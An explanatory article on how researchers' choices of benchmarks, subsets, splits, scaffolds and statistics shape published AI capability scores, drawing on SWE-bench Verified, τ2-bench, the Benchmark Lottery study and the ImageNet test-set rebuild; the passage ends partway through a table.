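# How researchers' choice of test sets affects claims about AI capability

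## Test sets, scores and the choices behind them

Researchers find out what an AI model can do by giving it a test and counting how much it gets right. The questions or tasks in the test are its *items*. An item can be a multiple-choice chemistry question or a bug to fix in a real program. A grader marks each result right or wrong, or scores it on a scale. A *benchmark* is a collection of items with a fixed way of scoring them. Its result is usually published as a single percentage. Companies, journalists and governments use these percentages to compare models, judge how fast AI is improving, and decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards.

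Researchers have to choose the items in a test set, and there is usually more than one sensible way to do it. So two careful teams can test the same model on the same skill and publish scores that differ by a tenth of a point or by fifty points.

### From a pool of tasks to a headline number

In August 2025 the AI company OpenAI released its model GPT‑5. Near the top, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reported a score of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified. In this benchmark, a model gets the code of a real project and a description of a fault, and must write the repair. The score is old now, but one can trace it back to where the tasks came from.

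Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the benchmark *SWE-bench* from projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) from 12 popular projects written in Python. They kept a change only if it resolved a reported issue and came with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it. This left 2,294 tasks. These choices limit the benchmark to one programming language, 12 popular projects, and issues for which somebody had written a test.

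OpenAI then made a smaller set from SWE-bench. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers assigned to each. OpenAI discarded every task in which even one reviewer saw a serious flaw, such as a vague description or a test that would reject correct repairs. This removed 68.3% of the reviewed tasks. From the roughly 540 that remained, OpenAI took as many of the long tasks as it could and chose the rest at random, to reach 500. The same model, OpenAI's earlier GPT‑4o, solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of the new one. OpenAI conceded that the new set leaned towards easier tasks, but it also found that scores rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which fits its explanation that it had mostly removed impossible tasks.

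When OpenAI tested GPT‑5, it left out 23 of the 500 tasks because they did not work reliably on its computers. The headline score of 74.9% therefore means about 357 tasks solved out of 477. The score would be 71.5% if the 23 counted as failures and 76.1% if they counted as successes. This range matters because readers compared GPT‑5 with Claude Opus 4.1, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic that scored 74.5%. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, a news article, put GPT‑5 just ahead. The omission probably changed the score little, but even a small change could erase a lead of 0.4 points. Epoch AI, an independent benchmarking group, excludes 16 tasks for similar reasons. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, leaving them out moves the score of the smaller GPT‑5 Mini from 59.9% to 59.8%.

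Researchers also choose which model to compare against. OpenAI compared GPT‑5 with its own earlier o3, which had scored 69.1%, and gave GPT‑5 a short extra prompt to check its solutions thoroughly. OpenAI reported that the same prompt did not help o3.

That leaves the question of which benchmarks to put forward and how to combine their results. The same announcement gave a prominent place to τ2-bench, a test in which a model handles customer-service requests with the help of software tools. The benchmark has three parts:

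| Part of τ2-bench | GPT‑5 | o3 | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline | 62.6% | 64.8% | −2.2 |
| Retail | 81.1% | 80.2% | +0.9 |
| Telecom | 96.7% | 58.2% | +38.5 |
| Plain average of the three | 80.1% | 67.7% | +12.4 |

OpenAI led with the telecom result. It had a fair reason, because the telecom part of the test was only two months old and no model had scored above 49% on it in the test makers' own publication. The other two results are in a table at the end of the announcement, without the average. Depending on the row, GPT‑5 scores far above its predecessor or slightly below it.

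### Splits, held-out sets and saturation

Benchmark makers often divide their items into *splits*, each reserved for one use, such as training, public testing or private testing. Developers do not get to see the items in a *held-out set*, so they cannot train or tune a model on them. SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, has 1,865 tasks in a public, a commercial and a held-out split, according to Codesota's *SWE-bench* page. The public split has 731 tasks, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Codesota reports that GPT‑5 and Claude Opus 4.1 score about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, compared with more than 70% on SWE-bench Verified.

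Even within a single benchmark, a model's score can depend heavily on which tasks are counted. *Introducing FrontierCode*, from the coding company Cognition, presented three nested sets of programming tasks: all 150, the hardest 100 and the hardest 50. Kimi K2.6, then the best open model on the test, scored 37% on the full set, 16% on the hardest 100 and 3.8% on the hardest 50, according to The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026).

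Benchmarks also become *saturated* over time, meaning that leading models score so high that the test no longer separates them. The testing company Vals AI has stopped running SWE-bench Verified on new models for this reason. On its *SWE-bench Verified* page, as of 1 September 2026, the top three models score 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%, so the first and third differ by four tasks out of 500.

### Contamination and test settings

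Choosing a test set means choosing which items count. Two other problems move scores while the items stay the same.

One problem is *contamination*, where a model has been trained on the test items or their answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Shown only a snippet of the task description, GPT‑5.2 reproduced the original fix, including the class, the method and the exact condition that the human programmer had added. OpenAI also had engineers audit 138 tasks that o3 often failed. They judged 59.4% of these, about 82 tasks, so flawed that they were extremely difficult or impossible to solve. But a model that scores 97% on the later leaderboard fails only 15 tasks, so it must pass at least 67 of those 82. Either the engineers were too strict, or the models are using knowledge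 that the task descriptions do not contain.

Scores also depend on the settings of the test. In a newsletter post on why benchmarking is hard, Epoch AI divides these into how the benchmark is set up and how the model is accessed, and concludes that differences in both make it "hard to compare any two scores on the same benchmark". Epoch AI compared four widely used testing programs for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, and found four different prompts and three different default temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's answers are). One model's average score ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the prompt and temperature.

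In tests where a model acts over many steps, a larger part of the score comes from the *scaffold*, the software that gives the model its tools and runs it in a loop. Switching the scaffold changed GPT‑5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Compute affects scores through limits on how much text a model may produce before it answers. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens (word fragments) for GPQA-Diamond, and Epoch AI had to drop several of the model's hosts because they allowed fewer. Epoch AI found that the choice of host was the largest source of variation in open models' scores, mostly through errors and cut-off answers that graders count as wrong.

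### The standard error of a score

Even with every choice fixed, a score carries noise, because the items are a sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats them as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions; the quantity of interest is the model's average over that whole population. If a model answers a share *p* correctly, a single right-or-wrong item has variance *p*(1 − *p*). The average of *n* independent items has that variance divided by *n*, and its square root is the standard error:

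SE = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

A score of 50% on 200 items has a standard error of √(0.25/200), or 3.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from about 43% to 57%. If two models are tested independently and both score near 50%, the standard error of the difference between their scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, or 5 points. One model would have to lead by almost 10 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

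By this calculation, GPT‑5's 74.9% on 477 tasks has a standard error of 2.0 points. Its 0.4-point lead over Claude Opus 4.1 has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so it is not evidence that GPT‑5 is better. Its 5.8-point lead over o3 is two standard errors, just enough to be evidence of a real difference. The six-point spread that Epoch AI saw on GPQA-Diamond is also within the noise. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such calculations, points out that a 2-point gap is frequently noise even on a few thousand items, and that most evaluations still appear without error bars.

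The simple formula can overstate or understate the error. When two models answer the same items, they tend to fail on the same ones, so comparing them item by item cancels part of the noise. With a correlation of 0.5 between their answers, the 5 points in the example shrink to 3.5. But many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage of text, and the formula understates the error because those answers are not independent. On the reading test DROP, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. Using a model as the grader adds more error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, accounted for the choice of grading model and the wording of its instructions, and found that the naive standard errors were 53 to 70% too small in two applications.

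These corrections don't account for the choice of test set. A standard error estimates how much a score would vary if the items were redrawn from the same population. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro draw from different populations, and no error bar around GPT‑5's score on Verified would have included its 23% on Pro.

### Choices that depend on the data

Psychologists ran into this problem earlier. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) gave the name *researcher degrees of freedom* to the many decisions a scientist makes in reaching a result: how much data to collect, which observations to exclude, which measures to combine. They simulated experiments in which there was no effect to find, so a test at the 5% level should give a false positive one time in twenty. When a researcher could choose between two outcome measures or their average, the rate was 9.5%.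 When a researcher could drop one of three experimental conditions, it was 12.6%. It reached 60.7% when the researcher had both options and could also add participants if the first result was not significant and choose whether to control for gender. In a real experiment with 20 students, they also obtained the false result that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made people almost a year and a half younger.

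Researchers can choose among benchmarks and subsets of benchmarks just as experimenters can choose among outcome measures and conditions. Suppose a company compares two equally good models on ten independent benchmarks, and each benchmark has a 2.5% chance of showing the newer model significantly ahead. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or 22%.

Simmons and colleagues attributed such results to ambiguity about the right decision and the wish for a finding, not to malice. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that a researcher can go wrong even when performing only one analysis. If the researcher decides beforehand what to exclude and how to analyse the data, the usual error rates hold. Trying many versions and reporting the best is fishing, which is widely recognised as wrong. They thought the common case lies in between, where the researcher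 looks at the data and makes one reasonable choice, but would have made a different, equally reasonable choice if the data had come out differently. The usual error rates then don't hold, even though the researcher ran only one analysis.

A team that gets a disappointing score may read through the failures, find some items with broken grading and remove them. Every removal is correct, but nobody would have checked if the score had been pleasing, and nobody looks for items that a model passed by luck. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified was one-sided in this way, since it covered only tasks that o3 often failed. Dropping the flawed tasks and recomputing would have raised scores, but OpenAI used the audit to retire the benchmark and not to correct anyone's score, so the bias did no harm.

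In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) examined whether an irrelevant number sways language models' estimates, as it does people's. Across 2,430 defensible combinations of model, prompt and other details, the results ranged from a strong effect to a strong effect in the opposite direction. Vaccaro proposes preregistration (recording the choices before seeing results) for experiments like this one, but considers ordinary benchmarking safer because fixed test sets and standard metrics leave researchers fewer choices. That seems right for a single benchmark run in an agreed way, but Epoch AI's catalogue of settings suggests that such agreement is rare, and researchers would still have to choose which benchmark to run.

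### Rule-out tests and the two directions of incentive

Developers also use test scores to judge whether a model has reached a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator has said that stronger safeguards or other action must follow. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, gives the example of a model that can help people with basic technical training create and deploy biological or chemical weapons. To check for this ability, developers may compare the new model's scores on biology benchmarks with those of an older model already judged safe. They may also test the model on a skill that experts believe is a barrier for novices, such as laboratory technique, or have novices work through a simulated attack with and without the model's help.

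Each of these can serve as a *rule-out test*. If the model fails, the developer concludes that it lacks the dangerous capability. A pass leaves the question open, so further testing follows. The inference from failure holds only if the items are no harder than the real danger requires, because a dangerous model can fail harder ones. The test also rules out nothing if the items are so easy that every model passes.

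Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that passing a test proves a model has at least that much ability, but failing one sets no upper limit, because nobody can tell whether the testers got the best out of the model. Their example is GPT‑4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of one class of software vulnerabilities in a published benchmark. When other researchers gave the same model a better scaffold, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. They accept that, in principle, failure would be informative about misuse by people if the testers were reliably better than any attacker at drawing out a model's abilities, but they doubt that current testers are.

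A company launching a product gains from a test that shows improvement. When the same company is deciding whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, it may gain from a test that shows none, since crossing the threshold can mean costly safeguards or a delay. OpenAI has used SWE-bench Verified in both situations. It built the test in 2024 under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, to track whether models could act autonomously, and a year later used it to advertise GPT‑5. In the 2024 announcement, OpenAI noted that GPT‑4's score on an easier subset of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% with one scaffold to 28.3% with another. The choice of scaffold could therefore help a company promote a model or argue that it falls below a threshold.

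In 2024, OpenAI acted against the second temptation. It worried that flawed tasks made models look less capable than they were, and filtering them out doubled GPT‑4o's score on a test for danger. This is only one case, and the product incentive also favored a higher score. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers separate the staff who assess a model from the staff who build it. This helps with objectivity, but both groups still work for the company that faces the consequences if a model crosses a threshold.

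## Choosing which benchmarks to report

OpenAI's GPT‑5 announcement prominently featured the telecom part of τ2-bench, one of the benchmark's three parts. Companies also choose among hundreds of whole benchmarks. An announcement has room for only some of them, so two companies can each publish accurate scores on respected tests and each appear to be ahead.

### The benchmark lottery

Researchers often bundle several tasks into a *suite* and rank models by their average score. In *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), Dehghani, Tay and colleagues at Google tested how much these rankings depend on the choice of tasks. They argued that a method needs luck as well as merit to rank well, because the tasks its field has settled on must happen to suit it.

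"The Benchmark Lottery" re-ranked 55 models on different combinations of the eight language tasks in SuperGLUE, then a standard test. Across the 70 possible sets of four tasks, six different models came first, and there were almost 60 different top-three lists. Rankings of image models also depended on the tasks chosen. On VTAB, a suite of 19 image tasks, 12 of the 32 models came first on at least one task. A different model also won each of VTAB's three groups of tasks: ordinary photographs, specialist images such as medical scans, and the layout of a scene.

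Long Range Arena compares eleven versions of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, on long inputs. A version called BigBird had the best average score but did not come first on any single task.

| Tasks counted | Winner |
| --- | --- |
| All five | BigBird |
| All except text classification | BigBird |
| All except text retrieval | BigBird |
| All except path-finding | Original transformer |
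| All except ListOps (operations on nested lists) | Sparse Transformer |
| Path-finding only | Performer |

Dehghani and colleagues list the winners for 26 combinations of these tasks. BigBird wins nine, and six other models win the rest. The developers of any of these seven models could have chosen a plausible set of tasks on which their own model came first.

The choice of tasks only partly determines how models rank. Three of the model designs tested on SuperGLUE never reached the top five in any published combination of tasks, so a suite can identify weak models even when it cannot reliably rank the strong ones. Some changes in first place also occur because models are better at different tasks, while others may be noise between models that were nearly tied.

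The averaging method can also change how programs rank. On a suite of 46 Atari video games, the same programs ranked differently by mean than by median, because programs score thousands of percent above human level on a few games and those scores dominate the mean.

A field can limit researchers' freedom to choose their tests by agreeing on a suite, which reviewers enforce by asking why a paper has no results on a well-known test. But a method's results then depend partly on which tasks the suite happens to include. Seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, ask how two or more pieces of text relate to each other, which favours transformers. Researchers who build recommender systems (software that suggests films or products) had no agreed suite and used different data, splits and measures of success. In one case, the same methods swapped places when the measure changed. Dehghani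 and colleagues called making such choices "rigging the lottery", though they thought that researchers often did it unknowingly. They added that researchers leave out experiments that went badly, often to avoid negative reviews.

### What developers highlighted in 2025

By 2025, AI companies were announcing their main results in blog posts and press releases, where no reviewer can insist on a particular test. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded every benchmark in the main announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. The developers were Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral, the Allen Institute for AI and the Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Their dataset, Benchmarking-Cultures-25, contains 231 benchmarks.

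The developers' selections overlapped little. Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63%) were used by only one developer, and 89 (39%) appeared in the announcement of only one model. Judging by the published percentages, only about 17 were used by six or more of the 11 developers. AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, was the most common and appeared in 47% of the announcements analysed. The tenth most common appeared in 25% and the fifteenth in 16%. Western and Chinese developers also favoured different benchmarks. MMMU, which asks college-level questions about images, ranked second among Western developers and 30th among Chinese developers.

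Most of the benchmarks that developers used in 2025 were also recent, with 28% released that year and another 32% in 2024. Over the year, developers mentioned tests of mathematics, coding and general reasoning less often and tests of AI agents more often. All 12 benchmarks for strategic planning were new. Because the dataset covers only one year, it cannot show whether this turnover is speeding up.

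The small overlap between the benchmarks that developers highlight leaves a lot of room for selection, but it doesn't prove that developers picked their best results. Baack and colleagues recorded which benchmarks each developer highlighted, and nobody outside the company knows which others it ran. The study also left out model cards, the technical documents where companies often publish more scores. Developers also make different products, so their choices of benchmarks would probably differ somewhat anyway.

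Developers wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks and then used them on their own models, and 19 of those 36 were new in 2025. OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own. A company can have a good reason to build a test, since it may know best what existing tests miss, but it also gets to decide what earns a high score.

Developers changed their descriptions of what a benchmark measures. LiveCodeBench is a programming test, but developers presented it as one in only 54% of the announcements that used it. In others, they listed it under reasoning or agent abilities, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". If a developer can decide afterwards what a test measures, it has more tests to choose from when it reports a result for "reasoning".

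### The best of ten comparisons

Suppose a new model is as good as an old one on every benchmark, and the difference between their scores has a standard error of 5 points, as in the earlier example with 200 items. Any one comparison will probably show a gap of a few points, and either model is equally likely to score higher.

If a new model is no better than the one it is compared with, a developer that runs *k* independent comparisons and reports the best is in effect drawing *k* random numbers from a bell curve centered at zero and keeping the largest. The chance that all *k* draws fall below *x* standard errors is Φ(*x*)*ᵏ*, where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a single draw does. From this distribution, the largest draw averages 0.56 standard errors for two draws and 1.54 for ten. With a standard error of 5 points, the best of ten comparisons will therefore show the new model ahead by 7.7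 points on average.

| Comparisons run | Average lead in the best one | Chance that at least one significantly favours the new model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 points | 2.5% |
| 2 | 2.8 points | 4.9% |
| 5 | 5.8 points | 12% |
| 10 | 7.7 points | 22% |
| 20 | 9.3 points | 40% |
| 50 | 11.2 points | 72% |

The last column uses the formula from the previous section, 1 − 0.975*ᵏ*. A reader who knows *k* can correct for it. With ten comparisons, keeping the overall chance of a false lead near 2.5% requires testing each one at the 0.25% level. A lead then has to reach 2.8 standard errors, or 14 points, compared with 9.8 points for a single planned comparison. But readers rarely know *k*, because an announcement that reports three benchmarks looks the same whether the company ran three or thirty.

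Real benchmarks are correlated, which lowers both figures. Suppose that the errors in any two of the comparisons have correlation *ρ*. Each lead is then partly luck shared by all the benchmarks and partly luck specific to one. Choosing the best benchmark exploits only the specific part, which is √(1 − *ρ*) times the size of the total, because the shared part raises or lowers every result together. With ten benchmarks and a correlation of 0.5, the average lead on the best one falls from 7.7 to 5.4 points, and the chance of a significant lead falls from 22% to about 14%. With a correlation of 0.8, the figures are 3.4 points and about 9%. At a correlation of 1, the developer gains nothing by choosing. Correlation also means that a company that honestly shows its model ahead on all of ten closely related benchmarks has much less evidence than ten independent wins would provide.

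The calculation assumes that the two models are equal on every benchmark. If they are equal only on average, selecting the best result produces a larger lead. Suppose the true differences also vary from benchmark to benchmark, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The noise and the true differences together then have a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²), or 7.1 points, and the best of ten independent results shows a lead of 10.9 points. Adding items to each benchmark would shrink the noise, but even with no noise the best result would still show a lead of 7.7 points. That lead would be real and would hold up in every retest, but it would not be typical of the model. GPT‑5's telecom lead over o3 is probably real but atypical in this way, since it is far too large to be luck and hardly extended to the rest of the benchmark.

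### How many leads hold up

Oh (2026), in *Position*, checked how often a lead in average score survives a closer look. Oh used ten public leaderboards as they stood at the end of 2025, covering language, images, speech, video, tables of data and forecasting. On each, Oh took the top 20 models (14 on the two forecasting boards) and compared every pair, which makes 1,702 pairs in all. The model with the better average then had to pass three checks:

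- Its average lead is more than a fifth of the standard deviation of the leads across tasks.
- It wins on more than 60% of the tasks.
- Nobody can erase its lead by removing a fifth of the tasks or fewer.

According to the combined published rates, 52% of the leads failed at least one check. The rate was lowest on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, at 39%, and highest on one of the forecasting boards, at 75%. The third check bears most directly on the choice of benchmarks. On LiveBench, a suite of 21 tasks for language models, dropping four or fewer carefully chosen tasks could erase the lead in 36% of the pairs.

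Adding tasks did not make leads more reliable. On MMLU, leads failed about equally often whether Oh counted seven subjects or all 57. Oh attributes this to tasks within a benchmark sharing sources and formats, so that an extra task adds little new evidence. Failures were most common among the ten best models, which are the ones companies and journalists compare.

These results do not show that half of all published leads are false, because many of the 1,702 pairs are near-ties that nobody would advertise, and a model that is much better at a few tasks and slightly worse at the rest does have the better average. The thresholds are also conventions, but when Oh loosened and tightened them one at a time on MMLU, the failure rate stayed above 30%. The checks cover only the leaderboard's tasks, so they do not correct for benchmarks that a developer ran and left out.

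### Keeping every score

One way to limit selection is to use every published score, but then a skill with five similar benchmarks would count five times. Some benchmarks even share questions. MMStar, a test of questions about images, took 345 of its 1,500 questions from MathVista, and a well-known leaderboard averages scores from both. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, propose a four-step method that keeps all the scores but gives less weight to repeated or similar benchmarks.

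1. Collect the scores that developers have published, keeping those with a documented source and a usable scale. This gave Lin and Lin 5,371 scores for 354 versions of models on 148 benchmarks. Only 10% of the possible combinations of model and benchmark had a score.
2. Give each benchmark a curve that links a model's general ability to its expected score. The curve has the form Φ(*a*(*θ* − *b*)), where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* the benchmark's difficulty and *a* how sharply scores rise with ability. This puts easy and hard benchmarks on one scale.
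3. Use a language model to turn a short description of each benchmark into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions end up close together. Count how crowded each benchmark's surroundings are. The benchmark itself counts as 1, a copy adds another 1, and more distant neighbours add less. The benchmark's weight is 1 divided by this count, so two identical benchmarks get half a vote each.
4. Estimate the curves and the models' abilities in turn, six times over, reducing the influence of scores that lie far from their curve. The final abilities give the ranking.

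Lin and Lin tested the new weights by adding four exact copies of one benchmark to the collection. The copies moved models by 1.9 places on average under equal weights. The new weights reduced this to 0.6 places, although one model still moved by 44. When only a quarter of the models had scores on the copies, models moved slightly more under the new weights than under equal weights. Lin and Lin fixed this by counting, for each model, only the benchmarks on which it has a score.

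The researchers also tested whether keeping every score improves predictions. They used either a selected suite of ten benchmarks or the full collection to predict how models would rank on benchmarks they had set aside. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.77 with the ten and 0.80 with the full collection. Equal weights produced almost the same gain, so the gain came from the extra scores, not the weighting. When the researchers removed 38 benchmarks that different developers had run in conflicting ways, the gain shrank and was no longer statistically significant after correction.

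The method corrects for similar benchmarks in the collection but not for selective reporting, because scores that developers never published are not in the collection. Lin and Lin simulated selective reporting with 30 older models whose results on 143 tasks were almost complete. They hid three quarters of the scores used to rank the models. When they hid scores at random, the ranking had a correlation of 0.17 with results on other tasks. When they made high scores much more likely to stay visible, the correlation fell to 0.11, and equal weighting did about as badly. They could not estimate how much selective reporting has affected the real collection, because the unpublished scores are unknown.

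### Good reasons to drop a benchmark

Developers also have honest reasons to leave a benchmark out. Dehghani and colleagues describe a typical life cycle in which a benchmark becomes popular, models improve until the field considers it solved, and researchers compete over the last hundredth of a percent. Someone then publishes a harder version, as happened with the reading test SQuAD. A developer that kept reporting every old benchmark would fill its announcements with saturated tests. A benchmark can also turn out to be faulty, and OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified for this reason. Some benchmarks don't apply to a given model, such as MMMU, which includes images and so can't be used to test a model that reads only text.

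Outsiders can check some of these reasons for dropping a benchmark. Saturation is the easiest to check because the leading scores are public. Dropping a benchmark hides almost nothing if the best models all score between 96% and 97%, but saturation does not explain the omission if their scores range from 50% to 70%.

A developer's claim that a benchmark is faulty is more convincing if the developer applies the same standard to tests on which its model does well. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research directly contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. More than 60% of the mentions of the exam that Baack and colleagues found in announcements came after that report. They conclude that criticism of a benchmark's quality has little effect on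 its popularity.

Biology, medicine and chemistry make up 18% of the exam, so if the same error rate held for all those questions, about 5% of the whole exam would have errors. Researchers found label errors in 6% of the test images of ImageNet, a long-standing standard for image recognition, and the field kept using it. Keeping the exam is therefore defensible, but a developer that keeps it can't convincingly drop another benchmark over an error rate of 5%.

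Irrelevance is the hardest reason to check, because the company decides what its model is for. But if it reported the benchmark for its previous model of the same kind, left it out this time, and brings it back when a later model does well, relevance was probably not the reason. For all three reasons, a decision to drop a test is more credible if the company announced it before it had the new model's score. It is also more credible if the company publishes the score anyway, in an appendix or a model card, as OpenAI did with GPT‑5's airline result.

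The most direct way to check whether a company's choice of benchmarks is misleading is for outside testers to run the ones it omitted. If the model compares with its rivals about as well on those as on the highlighted ones, the omissions did no harm. If it does consistently worse, the selection made the model look better than it is, whatever the company intended. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests, already has some of the data for this comparison. The copy of its results that Lin and Lin used has scores for 64% of the combinations of 605 model versions and 14 benchmarks. A fair comparison would also have to retest the highlighted benchmarks with fresh questions, because the best of ten results should fall somewhat on a second try even if nobody chose it in bad faith.

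## Choosing the split or replacing the test set

To retest a model on fresh questions, researchers must choose where those questions come from. They can divide an existing collection in a new way, build a new collection using the original method, or use questions that the benchmark's maker has kept secret. The choice has changed scores by more than ten points and, in some cases, which model scored highest.

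### What a split estimates

Researchers traditionally train a model on one part of a dataset and test it on another. Developers now train language models on much of the internet, so the main concern is whether a model or its developer could have seen the test items. How researchers split the data also determines which tasks outside the test the score applies to.

| Split | Items in the test | Tasks the score speaks for |
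| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | A fixed part that everyone uses | Tasks like that part, as long as nobody has tuned a model to it |
| Random | A new random draw from the collection | More items from the same collection |
| Time-based | Items written after a certain date | Tasks of the near future, or tasks that a model cannot have seen |
| Deliberately different | Items unlike the training items, such as longer sentences | Tasks that differ from the training data in that one respect |
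| Private | Items that the maker withholds from developers | Whatever kind of task the maker chose to collect |

### Standard and random splits

The argument over standard splits began with part-of-speech taggers, programs that label each word in a text as a noun, a verb and so on. From 2002, researchers compared taggers on the same few sections of a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles. In *We need to talk about standard splits*, Gorman and Bedrick (2019) suspected that researchers had unconsciously fitted their taggers to those sections. They chose nine taggers whose developers had each claimed the best score at publication, and got six to run.

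Gorman and Bedrick reproduced the published ranking on the standard split. The Stanford tagger labelled 97.35% of words correctly and LAPOS 97.22%, a statistically significant lead of about 170 words in 130,000. They then shuffled the sentences into 20 random splits, retrained every tagger on each split and tested for significance again, with a stricter threshold to allow for the repeated testing. Most of the ranking held up, but the Stanford tagger was significantly better than LAPOS in only one of the 20 splits. When they used a version of the articles that an expert had relabelled, the Stanford tagger was never significantly better than LAPOS and scored lower in 14 of the 20 splits.

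Gorman and Bedrick concluded that the Stanford tagger was overfitted to the standard split and was no real improvement. This conclusion is a little strong for the original articles, because the tagger did worse than LAPOS in only two of the 20 splits and a small but real lead would not pass the strict threshold. The relabelled articles support the conclusion better. In either case, a researcher who looked only at the standard split would have been too sure of the result.

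All six taggers also scored slightly higher on the random splits than on the standard one. A likely reason, according to Gorman and Bedrick, is that shuffling individual sentences puts parts of the same article in both the training and test sets, so a tagger has already been trained on some of the article's vocabulary. In the standard split, for example, the word "asbestos" occurs 15 times in a single training article and only once in the test set, whereas shuffling would spread that article's sentences across both sets.

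Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, replied that this makes random splits a poor guide to how a program will do on new text. They trained programs for seven language tasks and tested each in several ways. One test set held only sentences longer than any in the training data. Another was an "adversarial" set, a cluster of similar items chosen to be as unlike the rest of the collection as possible. They also tested on new samples from similar sources, such as articles from the news agency Xinhua for a tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal*. Five of the tasks share a measure, the percentage of a guessing program's errors that the trained program avoids:

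| Task | Random split | Long sentences | Adversarial split | New sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 96.2 | 96.0 | 94.4 | 92.7 |
| Spotting swapped words | 80.8 | 69.5 | 70.6 | 45.0 |
| Word classification | 52.7 | 23.2 | 25.0 | 27.9 |
| Emoji prediction | 12.5 | 19.6 | −4.0 | 9.1 |
| News classification | 68.1 | 72.0 | 63.4 | 61.8 |

The random split overestimated performance on new samples for all seven tasks. The adversarial split came closest on average, but it still overestimated performance on four. The choice of test set could also reverse a ranking. When Søgaard and colleagues removed one layer from their tagger, its score fell from 96.2 to 95.2 on random splits but rose from 92.7 to 93.0 on the new sample, a significant gain. They recommended testing on several independently collected test sets, or on deliberately different splits if new data cost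 too much.

The two papers partly address different questions. A random split gives a fair estimate of a tagger's performance on more sentences from the same *Wall Street Journal* collection, but Xinhua articles belong to another population, perhaps with different labelling habits. Søgaard and colleagues would say that people build taggers to use on text beyond one old newspaper collection. Later studies did not settle the matter. *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability* (2024) cites work on speech recognition that favoured random splits over adversarial ones, and attributes the disagreement to the small range of languages, datasets and splits each study tried.

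The population also changes over time. Søgaard and colleagues trained two identical headline-writing programs, one on news from 1994–1998 and one on news from 1999–2003, then tested both on news from 2004. The program trained on older news lost about half of its advantage over copying the article's first sentence, partly because newspapers had been switching from "U.S." to "US". A random split across all the years would have hidden this loss.

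A time-based split can also expose answers that a language model has memorised. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues describe an early test of GPT‑4 on easy problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. GPT‑4 solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. The gap is too large to be luck and suggests that GPT‑4 had memorised old solutions, although the newer problems may also differ in style or difficulty.

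### Rebuilding ImageNet's test set

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, collecting photographs from the same website and a similar period and giving the same instructions to the paid online workers who checked the labels. Dozens of published models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the 10,000 new images than on the original test set. The accuracy of the model that did best on the original test fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

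Recht and colleagues divided the difference between a model's old and new scores into three parts:

1. the difference between its score on the old test set and its average over all images of that kind, which grows if researchers tune models to the old set;
2. the difference between its average over the old kind of image and over the new kind;
3. the luck of which new images ended up in the test.

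With 10,000 images, chance could explain about one point of the drop in accuracy. To separate the effect of tuning from that of a change in the images, Recht and colleagues compared older and newer models. Researchers had had more time to tune the newer models to the old test set, so if tuning had caused the drop, those models' gains should have been smaller on the new images. Instead, each extra point on the old test set came with 1.1 points on the new one, and the models' ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, though they could not rule out tuning that had inflated every model's score equally.

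They also showed how much a small change in the recipe matters. Several workers had looked at each candidate image, and the share who accepted its label is the image's *selection frequency*. Recht and colleagues built three test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled images:

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Match the original test set's frequencies | 73% | −11.8 points |
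| Take images with at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
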